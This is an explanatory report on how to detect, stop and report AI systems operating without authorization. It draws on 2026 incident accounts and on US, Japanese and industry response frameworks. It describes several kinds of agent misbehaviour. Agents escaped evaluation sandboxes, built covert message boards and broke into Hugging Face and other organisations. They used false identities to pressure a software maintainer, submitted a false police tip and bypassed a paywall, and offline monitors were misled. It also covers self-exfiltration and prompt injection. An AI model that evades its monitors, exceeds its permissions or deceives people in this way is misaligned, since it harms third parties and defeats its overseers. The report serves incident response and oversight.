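# Reporting and Response Obligations After an AI System Is Found Running Without Authorization

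## What counts as unauthorized operation, and who has to act

Unauthorized operation means an AI system running or acting in a place or way that the people responsible for it did not approve, whether or not harm has followed. Normally somebody has approved the operation, as when a developer starts a training run, an outside tester sets up an evaluation, or a customer pays for access. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which a computer can load and run. Each running copy is an instance, and many instances can run from the same weights at once. When a company gives an instance tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and leaves it to work through a task, the result is an agent.

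Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorized actions during training or evaluation, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Its author, an executive at the security company Mitiga, estimates that the number is probably above 80 and that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. A security vendor has an interest in large totals, and any total depends on what counts as one incident, but the 30 or so disclosures come from the laboratories. Whoever finds such a system has to decide what to stop, whom to tell and how quickly, usually before knowing what the system did.

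### Three forms

The best documented form of unauthorized operation is an approved agent that exceeds its task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the institute found 19 unauthorized real-world actions across 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had left internet access open and switched off some safeguards to see the full extent of what the agents could do, so the ratio can't be applied to commercial products. Another laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج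 الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust. The two counts come from different tests and probably use different thresholds, and neither supports a general rate.

This form of unauthorized operation is hard to detect because the agent has valid permissions. A purchasing agent may have access to a shop's checkout so that it can compare final prices, but its task doesn't authorize it to place an order. If it places one anyway, the access log will show a legitimate account using a legitimate tool.

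In the second form, instances run on the developer's own or rented computers without anyone's approval. They are unauthorized even if their tasks go as intended. An engineer may have skipped a sign-off, or an agent with access to the company's computing power may have launched more copies. In both cases, the instances use the company's machines and network but are not covered by its monitoring of approved work.

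The third form is a copy running on hardware that the developer does not control. A thief or an insider can copy the weights to such hardware. An AI system could also copy its own weights there, which researchers call self-exfiltration.

In practice, the forms differ in who can switch the system off. If an agent has exceeded its task, the operator can end its session. If instances are running on rented machines, the developer, or failing that the cloud provider, can stop them by shutting the account. If a copy is running on somebody else's hardware, the developer cannot switch it off and depends on the machine's owner or on the police and the courts. A single incident can involve all three forms. For example, an agent might exceed its task, obtain cloud credentials, use them to start new instances, and send the weights elsewhere. Staff who find one form therefore have reason to look for the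 others.

### Discovery before any damage

Legislators wrote most reporting laws to address harm that has already happened. An injured patient or a leaked customer database triggers the duty to report and also provides most of the report's contents, including who was harmed, how badly, and since when. Someone who finds an unapproved but apparently harmless system has no complaint from a victim and no loss by which to rate the severity.

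Specialists in AI incidents have often made the same assumption as the legislators. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a working definition of an "AI-induced incident" that requires the development, use or malfunction of a system to have caused harm. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also includes consequences in its definition of loss of control, which requires that human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose system and that unintended and potentially catastrophic results follow. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, does cover the earlier stage, because it separates incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. But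 its monitor of incidents and hazards draws on published news, so it would miss a discovery that a company keeps private.

Cybersecurity is a partial exception. For attacks on AI, Raunak and Cihon borrow a definition that covers an event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, so an attack counts before it has succeeded. But this definition applies only when the AI system itself is in jeopardy.

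Finding no damage also doesn't prove that none occurred. According to TechRadar, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and nobody detected it for 72 days. Anyone who had reviewed that model's activity in August and missed the tip would have called it harmless in good faith. This is a reason to treat early discovery as its own kind of emergency, because the finder may still be able to prevent harm but can't yet rule out that it has already happened.

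The opposing argument is mostly about cost. Protected logs, outside evaluators and careful reports take money and expertise, and Eurasia Review concedes that if only the largest laboratories could meet a standard, smaller teams would be less able to find and share dangerous failures. It proposes common templates and narrow disclosure rules. That seems right for a brief record of a contained event, but it is less persuasive when nobody knows the extent of the incident, because the expensive part is then the investigation, which the company would have to pay for anyway.

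### The October 2026 definitions

The US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* on 16 October 2026. Its definitions do not depend on harm. The title uses "super intelligence" (SI) because an executive order of 29 September requires US executive agencies to use that term for AI. The new term covers the same technologies, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports.

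The central term is the control incident, which the agencies call an "SI control incident". According to National Law Review, it occurs when one or more agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those measures to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. In a near miss, no control incident occurs, but at some point one was imminent or the operator could reasonably have foreseen the risk of one. Neither definition mentions injury, loss or cost, so an agent that evades its monitor and does nothing further could already meet the definition of a control incident.

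A control incident starts with the AI system itself, whereas a cybersecurity incident is an attack on a system or the information on it. A control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery in unauthorized ways, contacting outside parties and making unauthorized payments. The categories overlap when an agent breaks into another organisation's computers, which is a control incident for the agent's operator and an ordinary security breach for the other organisation.

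The most important word in the definition is "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. The definition therefore excludes two familiar kinds of failure. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. In a backdoored model, someone has deliberately planted a behaviour that a later trigger sets off. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed by an adversary, because they want to isolate cases in which an agent departed from its mandate without anyone directing it to.

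The exclusion makes sense because an investigator who suspects prompt injection looks for the hostile text and its author, while one who suspects a control incident examines how the developer trained the model and how the operator framed the task. Recording the two together would also distort any estimate of how often agents go wrong without hostile instructions. According to Lebanon24's summary, BeyondTrust objects that the distinction is difficult to apply because the agent's intent is often unknown when the incident happens. The investigator can see which identity acted, what permissions it had and what it did, but these don't show where the idea came from.

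The objection is strong for the first hours and much weaker afterwards. Responders have to stop an agent that is misusing credentials whether or not someone told it to, so "uninstructed" should not affect the decision to act. It matters later, when the operator decides how to describe the event and what to change. The definition also doesn't clearly cover an employee who runs a model without permission, who is hardly an adversary but whose action the operator, as an organisation, did not direct.

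The whole document is voluntary. The agencies address it mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision. The Vanguard USA reports that CISA particularly has in mind "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. They ask operators to watch above all for copying of model weights, which can lead to the third form of unauthorized operation, and for models running without monitoring, which can lead to the second.

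### Who has to act

Five kinds of actor recur in the rules and cases. The developer trained the model. The operator is running it at the time, and may be the developer, a customer or an outside tester. The cloud provider rents out the computers, storage or platform on which it runs. An affected third party is anyone else whose systems, money or safety the AI system has affected. The authority is the public body that receives a report or can order action, such as a regulator, a cybersecurity agency or the police.

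In the British test, the institute was the operator, the companies that trained the models were the developers, and the maintainer who rejected the malicious code was the affected third party. Divided roles cause some incidents and complicate the response. In Anthropic's cases, TechRadar reports, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Each side presumably thought the other had closed the connection. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop wanted contracts to settle more of these responsibilities in advance, with stronger terms on incident notices and on what each vendor must do, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

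Third parties are in the weakest position, since they may not know that an AI system has reached them until someone tells them. TechRadar complains that the October document's advice was not for the organisations on its list of victims, because none of them was training or evaluating an agent when the incident reached it. This is partly fair. The agencies ask operators to notify affected parties, including those whose systems an agent only passed through, but the document gives a company that receives such a notice little guidance on what to do next.

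In the third form, it is unclear who counts as the operator. The definition of a control incident refers to controls that "the operator" imposed. Once a copy runs on a stranger's hardware, "the operator" can only mean the one it escaped from, because whoever runs the machine now may have imposed no controls or may not know the copy is there.

### The stages of a response

Security teams handle break-ins through incident response, which has a standard sequence. Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, lists its four phases in an abstract published by NIST (2026): preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Containment stops a system from acting or spreading further, eradication removes every unauthorized copy, credential and means of restarting, and recovery is the return to approved work.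 NIST's newer edition groups the same activities under six functions. According to ExecutiveGov, govern, identify and protect serve prevention and preparation, while detect, respond and recover deal with the event itself. The October practices follow a similar sequence of preparing, detecting, responding (shutting agents down and keeping the evidence) and recovering, with reporting running alongside the other stages.

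NIST itself has not settled whether the sequence suits AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST's report on the workshop warns that life cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete", and participants worried that agent failures could unfold faster than people can react. Containment is the obvious weak point. A responder can disconnect an infected laptop from the network, but an agent may have access to many tools and connected services at once, so isolating a single machine may leave the agent able to act through the rest.

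### The test case, and five moments in time

Suppose that at 09:00 on a Monday, staff at an AI company find 100 instances of one of its unreleased internal models running in a cloud account that nobody approved. The instances have been running for nine days, and nobody knows of any damage. The company is both developer and operator, and the cloud provider is a separate firm.

Five moments matter in such a case because a law's reporting deadline runs from whichever one the law names.

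| Moment | Meaning | In the test case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The unapproved running or action begins | Saturday, nine days earlier |
| First signal | A trace appears that a person or a monitor could have noticed | Unknown; possibly a charge on a bill in the first days |
| Discovery | A person recognises that the operation lacks approval | Monday, 09:00 |
| Attribution | Investigators establish which system it was, and who or what set it going | Still to come |
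| Notification | An affected party or an authority receives word | Still to come |

Accounts of real incidents often mix these intervals. TechRadar lists the 72 days for which the Philadelphia tip went undetected alongside the 84 days between a breach and OpenAI's notice to Australia, and the roughly four months that Google took to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. The first figure runs from start to discovery and the second from start to notification, while the third ends at confirmation, which is closer to attribution. A company could find a breach within a day and still notify on day 84, so the figures can't be used to rank the three companies by speed.

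By Monday morning the 100 instances have run for a combined 21,600 hours, which would take a single instance about two and a half years. At least four explanations fit. An engineer may have opened the account for an experiment and skipped the approval. A finished evaluation may have left behind a job that keeps restarting. An intruder with stolen credentials may be using the model. Or an agent working on an approved task may have obtained the credentials and launched the instances itself.

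If an agent launched the instances without instruction, the event is a control incident, and a significant one by any sensible reading, because unmonitored running is one of the two channels that most concern the agencies. If an intruder launched them, it is a cybersecurity incident. The engineer's experiment and the leftover job are neither, unless somebody shows that the instances did more than they were set up to do. All four cases are unauthorized operation, and they may look identical on screen at 09:00. Staff also have to establish how the instances got the model. If there is a copy of the weights in the unapproved account, whoever or whatever put it there could have sent another copy elsewhere during the nine days.

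## How unauthorized operation is discovered, and how long it takes

In the test case, nine days pass before anyone notices the unapproved instances. Many of the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 took months to discover, and several affected organisations had noticed nothing. The companies learned of these incidents through automated alerts, staff who saw something odd, complaints or tips from outside the company, and later searches of their stored records.

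### The routes to discovery

An automated monitor can raise an alert within minutes, but only for the work it covers and the behaviour it recognises. Conventional security tools watch networks, accounts and machines for signs of an intrusion. AI companies also use a second model to read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which the agent works through a problem before acting. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research work such as evaluations. The company acknowledges this in its technical report on the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

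OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. That is plausible, but the company already knew the details of the incident when it made the estimate. Anthropic tested its new monitors on transcripts of its own incidents. Live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Offline monitors, which examine the chain of thought, missed the case that worried the company most, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as part of a simulation.

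Staff can notice behaviour that no alert covers, but this helps only if someone is looking, realises that the behaviour matters and knows whom to tell. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents getting round their restrictions, but this did not prevent the intrusion at Hugging Face more than six weeks later.

Victims' complaints, which are how companies traditionally learn that a product has gone wrong, work badly here because the victim has to notice the intrusion, realise that an AI system carried it out, and establish whose system it was. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and recognised the work of AI agents, but did not publicly trace them to OpenAI. Neither of the two breached organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had detected anything.

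A victim's defences can also hide the problem by stopping its immediate effects. When one of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. When another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, a spam filter caught it. In both cases, apparently nobody asked where the package or the tip had come from, so Anthropic received no warning.

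Some outsiders try to trace unauthorized activity to its source. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that the research laboratory Transluce recorded a failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* reports that independent investigators also found more than ten previously undisclosed websites that OpenAI agents had used to communicate during a test that barred them from posting on the web. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had obtained an access key and were using its models beyond their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access had stayed open for several weeks and that Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes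 of learning about it. People rather than an agent were responsible, but as in the other cases, discovery took much longer than the response.

A search of stored records can find incidents that set off no alarm and bothered nobody, but it finds them late, and only in records the company kept and chose to search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and missed a set that also had internet access. It later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet use, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those more closely. The review found no further incidents as serious as the known breaches, although Anthropic later found milder ones.

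### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The best documented case involves all four routes to some extent, and it began about two months before the intrusion. On 12 May 2026, during a training run at OpenAI, an agent needed a file it could not reach. It left a note on an internal server that supplied agents with software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents came across such notes and began adding their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the same server, although their environment was supposed to prevent this. Around that time, an internal team observed both the message board and the internet access.

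Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated research workload created a repository on Hugging Face without authorization, using credentials that the platform's users had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the later intrusion.

On 11 June, OpenAI started training a new model designed to be highly persistent. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, takes this date from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The message board and the route to the internet were still available during the training. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some agents for probing their surroundings and for using improvised channels to collaborate. The failure to act in May therefore probably let OpenAI train its next model in an environment where using such gaps could be rewarded.

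That model and GPT-5.6 Sol then took part in ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. On 26 June, agents in the evaluation gained administrator access to the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

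Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it went down. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorized user account and other changes showing that the agents had gained administrator control of the server. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July, they rebuilt the server and blocked the flaw the agents had used, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

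The repair was partial because it addressed the way in but not the cause. The same kinds of agent went back to the same kinds of task, with access to a rebuilt version of the same server. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the live systems that serve its users. They combined exposed user credentials with flaws in the platform and used each success to gain more access. In under 13 hours, they went from a single foothold to control across several groups of machines. They ran their own commands on 41 machines, gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to their evaluation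 tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attackers had accessed OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual account activity on the package server, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. This activity targeted OpenAI's own systems and had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July, while investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. During its investigation, Hugging Face had also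 found the name of OpenAI's server and the account where the agents had stored the files. OpenAI then recognised that its agents were probably responsible for the attack, told Hugging Face the same day, and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

Identifying the source took evidence from both companies, and they compared it only because the agents had set off an alarm elsewhere. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role much later, possibly only when Hugging Face followed up the server name.

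In this case, attribution and notification both fall on 20 July, but discovery has at least three possible dates. If discovery means learning of the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, nine days after it began. If it means learning that agents were operating outside their limits, responders knew by 27 June at the latest, two weeks before the intrusion. If the late-May team understood that the internet access it saw was forbidden, discovery came 55 days before OpenAI told Hugging Face. A company can therefore report an incident on the day of discovery, as it defines discovery, weeks after its staff learned of the underlying problem.

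### Why the early signals did not reach the people in charge

OpenAI reports that, on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, who could have ordered a wider response, did not know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating with one another. On-call responders had identified the message board on 27 June, and another team had seen it a month earlier.

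In a letter to Anthropic that also discusses OpenAI's report, US Representative Greg Casar says that nobody escalated the significance of the May observation. OpenAI does not explain in its report what the team did next, so it is unclear whether the team told nobody or told someone who did not see the observation's importance.

The company's main explanation is that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual types of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take expertise from several specialist teams. This matches what happened in early July. Responders saw a compromised server, a familiar security problem, and responded in the usual way by closing the flaw, changing the credentials and informing the vendor. A specialist in model behaviour might have asked why the agents tried to get out and whether they would try again.

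The setting probably made matters worse. ExploitGym is designed to make models carry out attacks, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. When an alert led back to ExploitGym, the attack could easily have been taken for part of the exercise. OpenAI does not give this as the reason for the advice on 27 June, but it seems the most likely one.

OpenAI also had no rule requiring staff to escalate the question. It is now writing one that will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can decide to pause the work. It also aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects concerning activity.

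The signals look clearer now than they did to staff at the time. A note asking for a missing file may just seem odd, and a large company deals with many alerts that lead nowhere. OpenAI says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". That is a reasonable defence for the first notes in May, but a much weaker one for 5 July, when responders knew that agents had seized administrator control of an internal server, and the evaluations restarted two days later.

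### Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on Thursday 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic notified its evaluation partner, Irregular, and sent notices to the three organisations on Monday 27 July, but three days later it still had not reached one of them. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, four of them against the same organisation. BeyondTrust evidently counted these six runs as six "incidents".

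The search took about a day, so most of the delay was because nobody had looked. The transcripts contained plain warnings. In one, the model wrote early on that publishing its malicious package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it wasn't. The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have given a live monitor plenty of time to raise an alert. Anthropic concedes that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped find the problem sooner, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

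Anthropic found a fourth breach in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The breach had happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed the set of transcripts containing it. Anthropic attributes the omission to the volume of material and its wish to disclose quickly, which had led it to rely on an AI agent for the search. It has notified everyone affected but has not said when.

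In these cases, Anthropic knew from the start which model had acted, because it had the transcripts, but it took longer to explain why the model had done so. On 30 July the company said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew much of this in a later assessment, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs.

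The account of the damage also changed. The July post described access to a database with several hundred rows of one organisation's production data, and the later assessment adds that the model deleted records. Reporting early was still right, because the organisations could start checking their systems in July. But a first notice is a poor basis for judging an incident's severity, and its recipients need to be told of later corrections.

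Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats the UK AI Security Institute's July test, which also involved Claude Mythos 5, as a separate case.

### The false tip and the visa applications

Anthropic then extended its search to milder cases, in which a model had used real websites in ways the company did not intend. One was the tip to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, during an automated test on randomly selected websites, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a page that collects information about unsolved murders and submitted a form claiming to recall someone in the area who matched a description. Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police after another nine days, on 7 October, according to a police statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay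 in detecting and reporting the submission "unacceptable".

The nine days are harder to excuse than the 72. Finding one form among millions of transcripts is difficult, but by 28 September Anthropic knew that its model had submitted false information about a murder. The spam filter had stopped the tip from reaching investigators, but unless Anthropic knew this, it had to allow that detectives might be following a false lead.

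Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website. All were incomplete and the department did not process them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. A State Department official dated 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), an opinion column. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* instead places all 20 in 2026. The August 2025 date is better sourced because it comes from the department that received the forms, though only through the column. If it is right, the 19 applications went unnoticed for more than a year.

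Anthropic discovered the incidents involving government systems in late September, according to the White House, and told officials about the applications on 8 October. The White House responded by demanding that companies disclose such events.

### Australia, Google and Meta

An OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency, on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. TechRadar also reports this 84-day interval but doesn't say when OpenAI discovered the breach. That date would show how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow reporting. OpenAI may have found the breach in September and reported it promptly, or found it in July, while reviewing its agents' activity after the Hugging Face intrusion, and withheld the news for weeks.

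Google took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May, but there is no firm date for when it first suspected the breaches or when the companies learned of them. TechRadar gives no dates for Meta's cases. The Australian and Google intervals come from a column by a security vendor's executive, so they deserve less confidence than the dates that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Philadelphia police supplied themselves.

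### The delays compared

The table counts calendar days. Where a company has published only the month, it gives the shortest and longest intervals that the month allows.

| Case | Start | Discovery | Notification | Start to discovery | Discovery to notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: intrusion at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days | Same day |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | Unknown | 10 September | Unknown | Unknown (84 days from start to notification) |
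| Anthropic: three breached organisations | April 2026 (earliest) | 24 July | 27 July; one not reached by 30 July | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 3 days; unknown for the one not reached |
| Anthropic: fourth breach | January 2026 | August | Unknown | 182 to 242 days | Unknown |
| Anthropic: false tip to police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |
| Anthropic: 19 visa applications | August 2025 or August 2026 | Late September 2026 | 8 October | About 13 months, or 2 months at most | About 1 to 2 weeks |
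| Anthropic: one visa application | May 2026 | Late September | 8 October | About 4 to 5 months | About 1 to 2 weeks |
| Google: three companies | May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (about 4 months to confirmation) | Unknown |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Wherever both intervals are known, discovery took longer than notification, usually by a wide margin. A law that sets a reporting deadline from the date of discovery can therefore shorten only the smaller part of the delay. Such a law could have brought the call to the Philadelphia police forward by about a week, but it could not have shortened the 72 days before discovery. To speed up discovery, a rule would have to require companies to monitor their agents or search their records.

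Long delays also destroy evidence. TechRadar warns that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. An agency that kept them for exactly that long and received a notice on day 84 would have had six days left to examine the relevant entries. In Anthropic's January breach, such logs would have expired before Anthropic knew it had anything to report. The victim would then depend almost entirely on the developer's account of what the model did.

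### The selection problem

The table includes only incidents that somebody discovered and made public. The incidents that take longest to discover are the most likely to be missing, because they may not have been found yet. Any average delay calculated from the table would therefore probably be too low. For example, on 30 July the longest possible delay in Anthropic's known breaches was 114 days. Within weeks, a fourth breach, from January, had raised that figure to at least 182 days.

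The number of known incidents also depends on how hard companies look, so it doesn't measure how often agents exceed their limits. Hugging Face's disclosure helped OpenAI recognise its own role, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search, and each wider search by Anthropic turned up more cases. The length of Anthropic's list partly reflects that effort, and a company that searched less would seem to have better-behaved agents.

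Some incidents stay private even after the victim knows. Anthropic told the office of Georgia's secretary of state that Claude had bypassed a paywall to collect aggregate voter data, and about three weeks passed before the matter became public. The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State’s Voter Data* cites a source who said Trump administration officials had unsuccessfully urged the office to disclose it. Anthropic also left the affected organisations unnamed in its October report, partly because some of them had asked it to. Victims may have good reasons to keep an incident private, but outsiders then can't check the company's account against theirs.

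The usual ways of discovering unauthorized operation are better at catching approved agents that exceed their tasks than at catching other forms. Nearly all the cases here are of that kind, and the developers could reconstruct what happened because they held the transcripts. Instances in an unapproved cloud account, as in the test case, may leave no transcripts where the company would look for them, and a copy on somebody else's hardware would leave the developer with none. No company has reported in any of these cases that a model copied its own weights to outside hardware. This is somewhat reassuring, because moving such a large file should be conspicuous on a well-monitored network. However, the searches that found most of Anthropic's incidents could not have found a copy that was already running elsewhere.

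## Stopping the system and preserving the evidence

OpenAI's response to the compromised package server in early July 2026 included most of the standard steps. But it covered only one server and one flaw, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

The October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA cover the same steps. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, seven of the ten concern work inside the organisation: preparation (practices 1 and 2), detection (3 and 4), evidence (5), shutdown (6) and restart (7). The agencies based the practices on NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a general guide for security teams. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argues in his abstract for NIST that every phase of the traditional sequence needs rethinking when the asset under attack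 is a model or an autonomous agent.

### Preparation

How fast anyone can stop an agent depends largely on practice 1. The agencies advise operators to give agents only the access their tasks need, run them on single-use machines where possible, and send necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only listed destinations. Responders can then cut an agent off in one place. The agencies also advise operators to build ways to terminate agents quickly and to map how code could relaunch itself or reopen access later. They want operators to design all these measures expecting that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses.

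Practice 2, which prepares the people, includes a severity scale, drills, a channel for outside reports, external auditors, and a risk assessment that may cover several runs. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project under the standards body OASIS, adds quarterly exercises in which staff talk through an imagined incident.

These measures protect only systems that the company knows about. The unapproved account in the test case has no monitored gateway or built-in stop, so responders can use only the cloud account's own controls. Emergency administrator access to every account opened in the company's name would help, but it wouldn't cover an account opened under another name.

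### Confirming what is running

The responder starts with a signal, such as an alert or an odd bill, and compares it with a record of what the company has approved. Under Practice 3, operators should write down each agent's security boundary and scope of action, and monitor four layers: the model, the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), the host machine and the network. Without a written boundary, a responder can't easily tell an agent that has left its task from one doing it in an unexpected way. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop also wanted detailed records of deployed models, agents, identities and outside dependencies.

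When staff check whether an operation was authorized, the easiest mistake is to accept a familiar explanation, as OpenAI's on-call team probably did with the June alert from ExploitGym. The opposite mistake is to investigate too much before acting. At this step the responder only has to establish that nobody approved the operation, and can investigate the cause later.

The agent's own explanation is poor evidence, and TechRadar advises companies to treat it as a claim. Processing it can also be dangerous. The agencies warn in practice 4 that the output under review may contain exploits aimed at the monitor, so a responder who pastes a transcript into an AI assistant could expose the assistant to hostile instructions. For this reason, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends running AI tools for forensic work in an isolated environment.

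### Who may order the stop

The Coalition's sample chart of responsibilities makes one person, the incident commander, accountable for declaring an incident and taking a model offline. An AI engineer carries out the shutdown, the legal team advises, and the communications team is informed. The Coalition tells organisations to define decision thresholds in advance but lets them choose what those are. Waiting for a lawyer could delay a shutdown at night, so a company that adopts the chart should let the commander stop the system first and consult afterwards.

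The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, leaves more of the decision to software. The institute assesses how far an organisation can follow a system's decisions and data flows in real time (observability) and how far it can limit the effects of the system's behaviour (controllability). In one hypothetical case, hidden commands in a report cause a factory's planning agent to order an unauthorized shipment. At a well-prepared company, an AI tool spots the abnormal command in the agent's logs, and a policy engine blocks the shipment and isolates the affected process while other work continues. In another case, about mislabelled training data, the response ends before any person intervenes. Executives such as the chief AI officer set the policy beforehand.

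The US agencies combine automatic shutdown with a human decision on restarting. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want shutdown policies for unintended activity, control failures, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. The monitor trigger is especially useful against unauthorized operation because being unable to observe a highly capable agent is reason enough to stop it, without any finding about what it did.

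| Framework | Who decides | What triggers a stop | How much stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 US practices | Preset rules stop affected runs; senior leadership decides on resuming | Unintended activity, control failure, monitor outage or tampering | Affected runs; similar agents pause |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Incident commander | Thresholds that each organisation sets | From single tools to the whole model |
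| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Policy engine, within rules set beforehand | Abnormal behaviour that monitoring detects | The smallest affected part |

The difference in scope comes mostly from the different risks that each body worries about. The Japanese institute writes for organisations that depend on AI for daily business, and it worries that a company unable to find the faulty part will shut down everything. That concern makes sense for a factory, but it has little force in the test case, where the 100 instances do no approved work and the company would lose almost nothing by stopping them all. Stopping only the smallest part also requires knowing which part is at fault, which nobody knows during the first hour.

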